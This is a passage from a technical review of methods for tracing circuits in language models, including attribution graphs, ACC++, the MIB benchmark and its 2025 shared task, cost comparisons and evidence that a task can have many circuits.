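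He and colleagues wanted an alternative to patching because patching can push a model off distribution, backup components can hide its effects, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the model's size. They believed theirs was the first work to locate interpretable circuits without patching. With the attention pattern fixed, an attention layer's output is a linear function of the features it reads. Each attention score before the softmax is a sum over pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side.

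The MLPs are not linear. Many activation functions have the form z·σ(z), where σ(z) acts as a gate on the input z. For each feature, He and colleagues hold the gate at its value for the full z and multiply it by the feature's share of z. They call the result the approximate direct contribution.

The OR and AND examples show what this choice does. An MLP can compute them from two inputs with the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), whose gate is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise:

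- AND = ReLU(a + b − 1). With a = b = 1 the gate is open, so a and b each contribute 1 and the constant contributes −1.
- OR = ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1). With a = b = 1 both gates are open, so a and b cancel and the constant gets all the credit.

These are the same scores that EAP gives. Avoiding patching therefore doesn't by itself reveal spare parts.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic deal with the MLPs by training a substitute for them. They worked with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method produces what they call an attribution graph in four steps.

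1. *Train the dictionary.* A cross-layer transcoder learns to predict the output of every MLP from a small number of active features. With x^ℓ for the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there are a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ), where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier ones write to it: ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′≤ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}. Training penalises both prediction errors and the number of active features.
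2. *Fit it to one prompt.* The researchers run the original model, then fix the attention patterns and the scaling factors in layer normalisation at the values they had. Wherever the dictionary mispredicts an MLP's output, they add the difference back as an error term.
3. *Compute the edges.* The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds inside the features. The edge from feature s to feature t is A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}, where w_{s→t} adds up every route from what s writes to what t reads, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Tokens and error terms also have outgoing edges, and the possible next tokens have incoming ones.
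4. *Prune.* The full graph can have millions of edges. The researchers take absolute values and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, which gives a matrix N. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

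Their main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features for writing its first letter in the right place, and these lead to features for writing "DAG". Other features detect that the text is inside an acronym that has already begun with N. The researchers manually grouped similar features, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts.

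They then tested the graph on the original model by giving each group of features the opposite of its normal value. Reversing the features for a word weakened those for its first letter. The features for writing "DA" weakened when the researchers reversed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts.

### How much the replacement reproduces

Without error terms or fixed attention patterns, the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model reproduced the model's most likely next token on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The set included only prompts that the model completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions. With the error terms, the output matches exactly on every prompt, but only because those terms add back whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce.

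A better measure is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error terms. Suppose the output gets 60 per cent of its input from a feature and 40 per cent from an error term, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error term. Only 30 per cent of the influence traces back to the prompt. In two example graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer dictionary and 0.37 with a separate dictionary for each layer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

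The dictionary has to reproduce the mechanism as well as the output. The researchers changed a feature and compared the effects in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over further layers. A cross-layer dictionary can also skip steps. For an analogy about Copenhagen, dictionaries for single layers showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, but the cross-layer dictionary collapsed the chain into features of the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides any interaction along the chain.

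Training a dictionary of features takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a dictionary of 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours. Each Edge Pruning search on CodeLlama-13B used about 1,120 processor-hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a dictionary can be reused for every later prompt, while Edge Pruning needs a new search for each task.

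Each graph describes only one prompt. The dictionary's weights also define feature connections that are the same for every prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found these mostly hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so the connection between two features can have a large weight even if they are never active together. For one example feature, which promotes the names of games, many more of the top connections made sense once the researchers weighted them by how strongly the features are active together on real text. They consider this fix imperfect, partly because it can rank a connection highly even when its weight is tiny.

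### Why a head attends where it does

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph does not explain why the model attends where it does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer but leaves out the whole mechanism, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. The IOI circuit would pose the same problem, since its S-Inhibition heads work by changing the Name Movers' attention.

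Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, trace precisely this part of the computation with a method called ACC++. Before the softmax, the attention score from position d to position s is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

The matrix Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of Ω, which breaks it into pairs of directions (u_k, v_k). A pair raises the score when the stream at d contains u_k and the stream at s contains v_k. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) had already traced IOI in GPT-2 small with such directions.

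ACC++ starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backward. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a possible signal, and uses integrated gradients to rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then subtracts them from the stored values, starting with the largest effect, and recomputes the weight until it falls below a threshold. The subtracted signals become edges, and the search repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them.

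On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges per prompt, compared with 205 and 639 for the method's predecessor. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest. The description fitted those texts significantly better than random ones in 63 per cent of cases for GPT-2 small, but only 31 per cent for Gemma-2 2B.

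ACC++ needs neither a dictionary nor a second prompt, but when it identifies an MLP as the source of a signal, it does not trace what caused the MLP to produce that signal. A signal that affects where a head attends may also have little effect on the answer. Franco and colleagues tested this separately by ablating signals on IOI, and found that the ablations often affected the model's performance.

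Anthropic released code for producing attribution graphs of popular open-weights models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. In their 2026 survey of related methods, Franco and colleagues mention two variants. Low-Rank Sparse Attention trains a substitute for the attention layers too, while another study traces circuits through the model's own MLP neurons and so needs no substitute.

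### What takes the place of the baseline

A component's contribution is the difference between having it and not having it, so each of these formulas needs a value to represent the component's absence.

| Method | Value that stands for absence | What the calculation holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | Zero | Attention weights and normalisation |
| Contextual decomposition | Mean over corrupted prompts | Nothing, but mixed products count as irrelevant |
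| Othello dictionaries | Feature at zero | MLP gates, and attention patterns when tracing outputs |
| Attribution graphs | Feature at zero | Attention patterns and normalisation |
| ACC++ | Signal at zero | Everything outside the head under study |

Information flow routes use zero as an implicit baseline. ‖y‖₁ is the distance from zero to y, so the proximity of a term measures how much closer the term is to y than zero is. In an attribution graph, a_s · w_{s→t} is the amount by which the input to t would fall if feature s were zero and nothing else changed.

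These methods therefore mostly replace the corrupted prompt with a baseline of zero. Zero does less harm here than in zero ablation because the later layers never have to process an unfamiliar value. It is also the usual value for a dictionary feature. In the 18-layer model, only about 88 of the 10 million features were active on an average token. But a calculation that holds everything else fixed cannot show how the model would respond to losing a component, for example by using a backup head.

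The graph also can't always show how features combine. Suppose one feature switches on when a + b exceeds 0.5, and another when a + b exceeds 1.5. If a and b are both 1, each feature receives two edges of size 1 and has an activity of 2. The graph looks the same for both, although either input alone would switch on the first feature, while the second requires both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove an input or look up the thresholds.

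Ameisen and colleagues accept that a graph is only a hypothesis and that testing it requires interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. This is reasonably good evidence that the graphs reflect real effects, but the tests on individual examples are lenient because the researchers chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect and kept the attention patterns fixed. Reversing a feature also gives it a negative value, which JumpReLU never produces. In the sum 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should therefore have given 92, as if it had added 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

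Researchers still use corrupted prompts when an explanation depends on features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about someone well known. On a question about Michael Jordan, the declining features are inactive, so they do not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", and they expect such pairs to be key to many future circuit analyses.

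## Measuring faithfulness and cost across methods

Researchers also use corrupted prompts to test a finished circuit. To measure its faithfulness, they have to replace the activations outside it with other values, so the test needs a baseline even if the search for the circuit never used a corrupted prompt.

The usual score rescales the circuit's performance so that 0 matches a model with every component ablated and 1 matches the full model. Write m for the measure of the output, C for the circuit, N for the full model, ∅ for the empty circuit and b for the baseline:

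f_b(C) = [m_b(C) − m_b(∅)] / [m(N) − m_b(∅)]

The baseline affects every term except m(N), because only the full model runs with nothing replaced. Suppose a researcher tests one IOI circuit twice. The corrupted prompts reverse the right answer.

| Logit difference (invented) | Means outside the circuit | Corrupted prompts outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit | 2.5 | 2.0 |
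| Everything ablated | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| Score | 2.5 / 4.0 = 62.5% | 6.0 / 8.0 = 75% |

With corrupted prompts, the circuit has a lower logit difference but a higher score, because the empty circuit's logit difference is much lower. The same output can also receive different scores under the two methods. A circuit that gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits has a logit difference of 0, which gives a score of 0 per cent with means and 50 per cent with corrupted prompts.

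Scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same baseline in the test, whatever they used in the search. IBCircuit, for example, used noise in the search but corrupted prompts in the test.

Researchers can evaluate a circuit by comparing it with one found by hand. Bian and colleagues kept 10 to 100 per cent of the nodes, in steps of ten, and counted how many at each size belonged to the hand-found circuit. This comparison needs no replacement values, but the reference circuit still reflects the baseline its finders used.

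### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods under the same conditions. One of its two tracks is about circuits. (The other is about locating single concepts in a model's internal vectors.) The circuit track uses GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B on four tasks:

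- *IOI*, as before.
- *Arithmetic*, with questions such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- *Multiple choice*, where the prompt contains the answer. It might state that a box is brown, ask what colour the box is, and list four lettered options.
- *ARC*, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a set of school science questions with an easy and a harder part.

The benchmark leaves out model-task combinations where the model answers fewer than three quarters of the questions correctly. It also leaves out arithmetic in Gemma and Qwen, which split numbers into digits. Eleven combinations remain, counting addition and subtraction as one task.

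*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set for finding circuits, a validation set for tuning, and two test sets. Each prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, which every test uses as the baseline. One test set is private, so researchers have to submit their circuits to get a score on it. For IOI, the private set contains names and objects that the public sets lack. The multiple-choice data include only 110 training prompts and 50 prompts in each test set.

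The output measure is the logit difference, with the corrupted prompt's answer as the wrong one.

Mueller and colleagues did not want the results to depend on one arbitrary circuit size. They take a series of circuits from each method, with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges. A node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as the matching fraction of them. With k for the proportion of edges kept, the two scores are

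- Circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, where higher is better
- Circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, where 0 is best

CPR and CMD differ in how they treat a circuit that outperforms the model. If f is 1.5 at some size, the extra 0.5 raises the CPR score but counts as an error under CMD. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make the model do well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its faults.

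A method's CPR and CMD scores usually come from two different series of circuits. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report that the benchmark ranks edges by signed score for CPR, which puts edges that work against the right answer last, and by absolute score for CMD. On IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.04 and a CPR of 3.20. The same series could not produce both, because if f averages 3.20, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, is at least 2.20.

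### How much each circuit size counts

The integrals run over k on an ordinary scale, which gives most of the weight to large circuits. Under the trapezoidal rule that Mueller and colleagues use, the weights come to roughly:

| Circuit size | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% of edges (five sizes) | 3% |
| 5% and 10% | 12% |
| 20% and 50% | 60% |
| Full model | 25% |

A good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds faithful circuits small enough to interpret. Suppose a method's circuits recover none of the model's performance with up to 2 per cent of the edges and match the model perfectly from 5 per cent on. Its CMD would be 0.03, which is what several leading methods get for IOI in GPT-2. Yet 2 per cent of GPT-2's edges is about 650, already more than most people could interpret.

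With the same weights, CMD is 0.75 and CPR is 0.25 if no circuit short of the full model recovers anything. Random edges have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, which is barely better than recovering nothing.

### Results by method

The table gives CMD for six of the eleven combinations. The first column of figures comes from a separate test, in which Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve IOI with a circuit they knew in advance, then measured how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Dashes mark combinations that took too much time or memory.

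| Method and search baseline | Known circuit (higher is better) | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen | IOI, Llama | Multiple choice, Qwen | Easy ARC, Gemma | Harder ARC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching, corrupted prompts | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.56 | – | – |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
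| EAP, means | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| EAP, learned constants | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 | – | 0.16 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
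| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, corrupted prompts | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |

Gradient methods on edges do best overall. Mueller and colleagues report that EAP-IG with blended prompts does best on average for both scores. Its lead in CMD is small. It averages about 0.07 over the eleven combinations, compared with 0.08 for plain EAP and 0.09 for the version that blends each layer's activations instead. The activation version falls behind because of ARC in Llama. On the other nine combinations, its average is slightly better.

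Exact patching scores best on IOI in GPT-2 but does badly in Qwen, which is surprising because EAP only approximates what exact patching measures. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave exact patching too few examples because it is so slow. They add that the effect of removing one edge may poorly predict the effect of removing many together. Yet uniform gradient sampling, which learns the edges jointly, only ties with the gradient methods on IOI and does worse on multiple choice. Its CPR scores are also less competitive, as expected, because its search rewards matching the model rather than outperforming it.

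This is a limited test of joint optimisation. It covers only one such method on three combinations, and it gives little weight to circuits with a few per cent of the edges, where earlier studies had found the advantage of learned masks.

Information flow routes, the only method that uses neither patching nor gradients, is the weakest edge-scoring method, except in Qwen, where exact patching does worse. It works fairly well for arithmetic in Llama, with a CMD of 0.18, but it does worse than random edges on two other Llama tasks and barely beats them on any task in Gemma. The way the benchmark measures circuit size puts node methods at a disadvantage, because each node they keep counts all its outgoing edges toward the budget.

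### The search baseline in the benchmark

The three versions of EAP differ only in their baseline. On IOI in GPT-2, corrupted prompts give a CMD of 0.03, while means and learned constants give almost ten times as much. Mueller and colleagues expected this, partly because the corrupted-prompt version looks for circuits under the same conditions used to test them.

The order reverses when the methods are compared with the known circuit. Mean baselines score 0.78, learned constants 0.77, and corrupted prompts 0.73. EAP-IG with blended prompts, which performs best overall, scores 0.71. This is the only column whose scores don't involve replacing the rest of the model with values from a corrupted prompt, so it is the fairest one for methods that search without corrupted prompts.

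This evidence also comes from just one artificial model on one task. Random edges scored 0.44 where chance is 0.5, so gaps of 0.05 could easily be noise. Exact patching scored 0.28, but too few examples would normally pull a ranking towards 0.5, not well below it. The method must therefore have ranked the true edges low systematically, perhaps because of the signs of their effects.

Model size may matter as well. EAP's CMD averages 0.22 with means and 0.07 with corrupted prompts over the six combinations in the three smaller models. Over the five in Llama, it averages 0.15 and 0.10. Searching with means instead of corrupted prompts therefore raised CMD less in the largest model, even though the test favoured corrupted prompts. Mueller and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and the mix of tasks differs between the two groups, so it could be a coincidence.

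The benchmark does not really test the case for learned constants. Li and Janson learn the constants together with the mask, but Mueller and colleagues, to save computation, first trained the constants to keep the task loss low and then ran EAP with them. They also ran uniform gradient sampling only with corrupted prompts, and did not include IBCircuit or DiscoGP. The results therefore contain no joint search without a corrupted prompt.

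### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark for a competition in 2025. According to Arad and colleagues, three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods, on the theory that each may be biased towards different components. They tried three combinations:

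- the average of the edge scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG
- Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores instead of from scratch
- the average of all four sets of scores.

Edge Pruning's mask values range from 0 to 1, so they don't show whether an edge helps or hurts the right answer. To average them with the other scores, the team had to get each edge's sign from either EAP-IG or the slope of the output measure with respect to the mask.

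The average of all four did best. On the private test sets, over two IOI combinations and one of multiple choice, it raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.83. The average CMD, which measures how closely a circuit follows the model, was 0.03 for both. Mondorf and colleagues describe the result as more precise circuit identification, but an improvement in CPR alone means that the circuits favour the right answer even more strongly, when they already favoured it more than the model did. Edge Pruning with the head start had a slightly worse average CMD than EAP-IG, at 0.04.

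Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG's scores and changed how the edges get chosen. The usual procedure is greedy. It starts at the output, works backwards, and adds the highest-scoring edges that feed the parts already chosen. They made three changes:

- *Filtering.* When they computed the scores on ten resamples of the data, 9.1 per cent of the edges changed sign at least once for IOI in GPT-2, and 6.5 per cent for multiple choice in Qwen. They drop edges whose scores are this unstable.
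- *A quota.* They fill a fixed share of the circuit with the most helpful edges before choosing the rest by absolute score.
- *Exact selection.* They use integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score.

The combination that worked best for each measure on validation data improved CMD in four of six cases on the public test sets, never by more than 0.003, and CPR also in four of six. The clearest gain was on IOI in Qwen, where CPR rose from 2.27 to 2.51.

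In early experiments, exact selection produced circuits with much higher total edge scores than the greedy procedure did, but these circuits were barely more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues infer that the scores do not closely match the edges' true importance. Another possible reason is that summing the scores assumes that the edges' effects are additive, which is false for redundant edges such as the two inputs of an OR gate.

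The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.02 for this method on IOI in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. They see no clear winner among the entries because the ranking depends on the measure.

### Later scores and their comparability

Later papers have kept using the benchmark, but their results sometimes differ. For EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2, the CPR is 1.85 in the original results, 2.49 in the tests by Nikankin and colleagues, and 0.97 in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026). All three report a CMD of about 0.03. *Circuit Fingerprints* also claims that its own method performs comparably to EAP and EAP-IG. In that paper, CPR and CMD add up to 1 for GPT-2, as they would if both were computed from the same circuits and no circuit outperformed the full model. The paper presumably ranked edges by absolute score for both measures.

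CMD has been steadier elsewhere too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which tries relevance patching in place of integrated gradients, reports a CMD of 0.19 for node attribution with integrated gradients on IOI in Llama, compared with the original figure of 0.17.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows that the two measures, CPR and CMD, can favor different methods. It introduces JuntaLearner, a search designed to account for interactions, and compares it with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the model. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs are about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than the 0.75 of circuits that recover nothing.

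### Keeping whole nodes or only the chosen edges

A score also depends on what the test leaves in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a circuit made of edges. An edge-level test keeps only the chosen edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any node with at least one chosen edge. They believe most circuit studies test whole components in roughly the source-level way.

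A source-level test can keep far more edges than the search selected. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 has 224 outgoing edges: 216 to the queries, keys and values of later heads, 7 to MLPs and 1 to the output. If a search selects only one of these, a source-level test keeps all 224. In the extreme case, a circuit with one edge from each of the 157 nodes that have outgoing edges would contain less than 0.5% of the model's edges, but a source-level test would run the complete model and give the circuit a perfect score.

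Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia open language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy from earlier in the prompt. Given A B C D, some other tokens, and then A B C, the model should continue with D. Source-level testing raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over edge-level testing. In the worst case, the edges ACDC selected could do very little of the task, and the extra edges included in source-level testing did the rest.

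Miller and colleagues' tests of the hand-found IOI circuit showed that keeping more edges doesn't always raise a score. But a test of the claim that particular edges carry out a task has to keep only those edges. A test of a claim about a set of heads can reasonably keep the connections among them, if the circuit's stated size includes those connections, as it does in the benchmark.

### What each method costs

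The table's run times for ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning can be compared directly because Bhaskar and colleagues ran all three on 200 IOI prompts with one H100 GPU. The times for node pruning and information flow routes come from other studies and possibly other hardware. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Method | Passes or training | Time on GPT-2 small | Memory on GPT-2 small | Large model it has run on | Main settings | Human work on prompts |
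|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One pass per edge | – | – | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Circuit size | Aligned pairs |
| ACDC | Up to 32,923 passes per threshold | 5.2 hours | – | Pythia 1.4B | Threshold, output measure | Aligned pairs |
| EAP | 3 passes | 21 seconds | 73 GB (whole dataset in one batch) | Llama-3.1 8B | Circuit size | Aligned pairs |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | About 5 times EAP | – | – | Llama-3.1 8B | Circuit size, number of steps | Aligned pairs |
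| Edge Pruning | 3,000 training steps | 46 minutes | 33 GB | CodeLlama 13B | Ten in one tuning run | Aligned pairs |
| Multi-granular node pruning | One training run | 350 seconds | 6.3 GB | Llama-3.1 8B | Size penalties, rounding rule | Aligned pairs |
| Uniform gradient sampling | One training run | – | – | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Size penalty | Aligned pairs, or none with learned constants |
| IBCircuit | One training run | – | – | GPT-2 XL 1.5B | Compression weight, circuit size | Clean prompts only |
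| DiscoGP | One training run | – | – | GPT-2 small | Two loss weights | Clean prompts and possible answers |
| Information flow routes | 1 pass | 5 seconds | – | Llama-3.1 8B | Threshold | Any text |

The last column assumes each method's usual baseline. With means or zeros, ACDC, EAP and the mask methods need no pairs either.

Based on the times Bhaskar and colleagues report, EAP takes about a tenth of a second per prompt, so it would take as long as Edge Pruning at around 25,000 prompts. EAP-IG is much slower when it blends activations instead of prompts, because it repeats the five steps for every layer. This requires 60 steps in GPT-2 and 160 in Llama, which has 32 layers.

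Memory limits some methods before time does. On larger models, Mueller and colleagues had to stop using uniform gradient sampling because it needed too much memory, while exact patching and learned constants became too slow.

The time for one run also excludes tuning. When Mondorf and colleagues used EAP-IG to give Edge Pruning a starting point, each run took 1,000 steps, but they tuned ten settings, including four learning rates and several targets for the circuit's size. Their automatic search tried only a sample of the 17,496 possible combinations, but each trial required another training run, and the best settings differed for each of the three combinations of model and task. Nikankin and colleagues likewise had to choose the quota of helpful edges separately for each case, and they left Llama out of their experiments because exact selection was too computationally demanding.

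The shared task did not compare running times. Many entries are missing from its results, but Arad and colleagues warn against using these gaps to judge how much compute a method needs, since a team may have lacked memory or access to processors before the deadline.

The benchmark includes corrupted prompts for its own tasks. On a new task, a researcher can search for a circuit without writing any by using noise, means or zeros instead. To test the circuit, however, they must either write corrupted prompts or use another baseline, which gives a score that they cannot compare with the published ones.

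## Whether a task has only one circuit

Comparing a search result with a known circuit makes sense only if the model has one circuit for the task. Many researchers write as if it does, with phrases such as "the IOI circuit", and expect a good enough search to converge on it. Chen and colleagues call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis, which holds that a unique, or nearly unique, part of the network carries out each function.

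The OR example casts doubt on the idea that a task has only one circuit, since either input alone gives an equally small circuit. If a task depends on ten separate ORs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small circuits, and some pairs of them have no OR input in common. It is less clear how many such alternatives exist in trained networks, and whether they are different mechanisms or different ways of dividing up a single mechanism.

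### Exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that a task has only one circuit, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. Eighty-five of these circuits gave the right answer every time.

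They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate that matched its values. XOR can be built from logic gates in many ways, including (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) and (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

Starting from the algorithm didn't lead to a single answer. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A group passed if swapping its values between inputs always produced the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

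As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because adding one harmless connection to a circuit makes it count as a new one. But Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained even when they preferred the sparsest circuits. Their result shows that the usual criteria can fail to pick out one circuit, but the networks are far simpler than a language model, so the same may not be true of GPT-2.

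### Two sheaves for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives in GPT-2 small by telling the search to avoid what it had already found. They used DiscoGP with masks on edges but not on individual weights. After a first run had returned a sheaf with edge set R, they added a fourth term to the loss:

Loss = L_fidelity + λ_s · L_sparse + λ_c · L_complete + λ_o · (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} p_e

Here p_e is the mask's current probability of keeping edge e, and |E| is the number of edges in the model. Keeping an edge from the earlier sheaf now adds a penalty. If the first run kept only input a of an OR, the penalty favors keeping b in the second run. With an AND, the second run either incurs the penalty for both inputs or fails at the task.

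On IOI they obtained two sheaves that always preferred the right name:

| | Sheaf A | Sheaf B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two sheaves share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many.

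Their nodes overlap much more, at 64 per cent. Each sheaf uses about 70 per cent of the model's nodes, so even randomly chosen sets of that size would overlap by more than half. The sheaves therefore differ mainly in how they connect the nodes.

The same procedure gave two accurate sheaves for each of the other tasks, which covered grammatical agreement and Python documentation. The two sheaves for each task overlapped by between 5.1 and 11.0 per cent, and every sheaf scored at least 91 per cent. Without the penalty, sheaves from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5 per cent on IOI. Chen and colleagues warn that researchers who try only a few starting points could mistake a figure like this for stability.

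### Twenty sheaves and a three-edge core

Chen and colleagues next ran the search 20 times for each task. The 20 IOI sheaves found with the penalty averaged about 930 edges and 99.6 per cent accuracy. Together they used 7,382 different edges, only 11 of which appeared in all 20 sheaves. In 20 runs without the penalty, 20 edges out of 6,560 appeared every time.

They conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, but the 11 shared edges are better evidence for one than that conclusion suggests. Twenty random sets of edges, each the size of a sheaf, would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the number of shared edges stopped falling after the sixteenth sheaf. With everything except the 11 edges set to zero, the model still produced the right name more than 90 per cent of the time.

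An exhaustive search within those 11 edges then found a sheaf of just three, with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent:

1. from the input to the MLP in layer 0
2. from that MLP to the value of head 10.7
3. from head 10.7 to the output

Chen and colleagues do not explain how this works, but the edges suggest an explanation. Nothing reaches the head's query or key, so these are the same at every position, and the head must spread its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice, so it gets twice as much attention as "Mary". Head 10.7 is one of the two Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of whatever name they attend to. It presumably lowers the score of "John" about twice as much as that of "Mary", which leaves "Mary" ahead. In the full model, the same head lowers the right answer's score.

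Chen and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that the three edges are dispensable, although the edges looked indispensable at first. Removing them from the IOI sheaves cut average accuracy to 52.3 per cent, and a search that could not use them found no sheaf above 80 per cent.

In an ablation of the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two, or all three, cut it to about 31 per cent. This is hard to explain, because the edges form a single chain and removing any one of them already breaks it. The lower figure is well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the damaged model must have favoured the repeated name.

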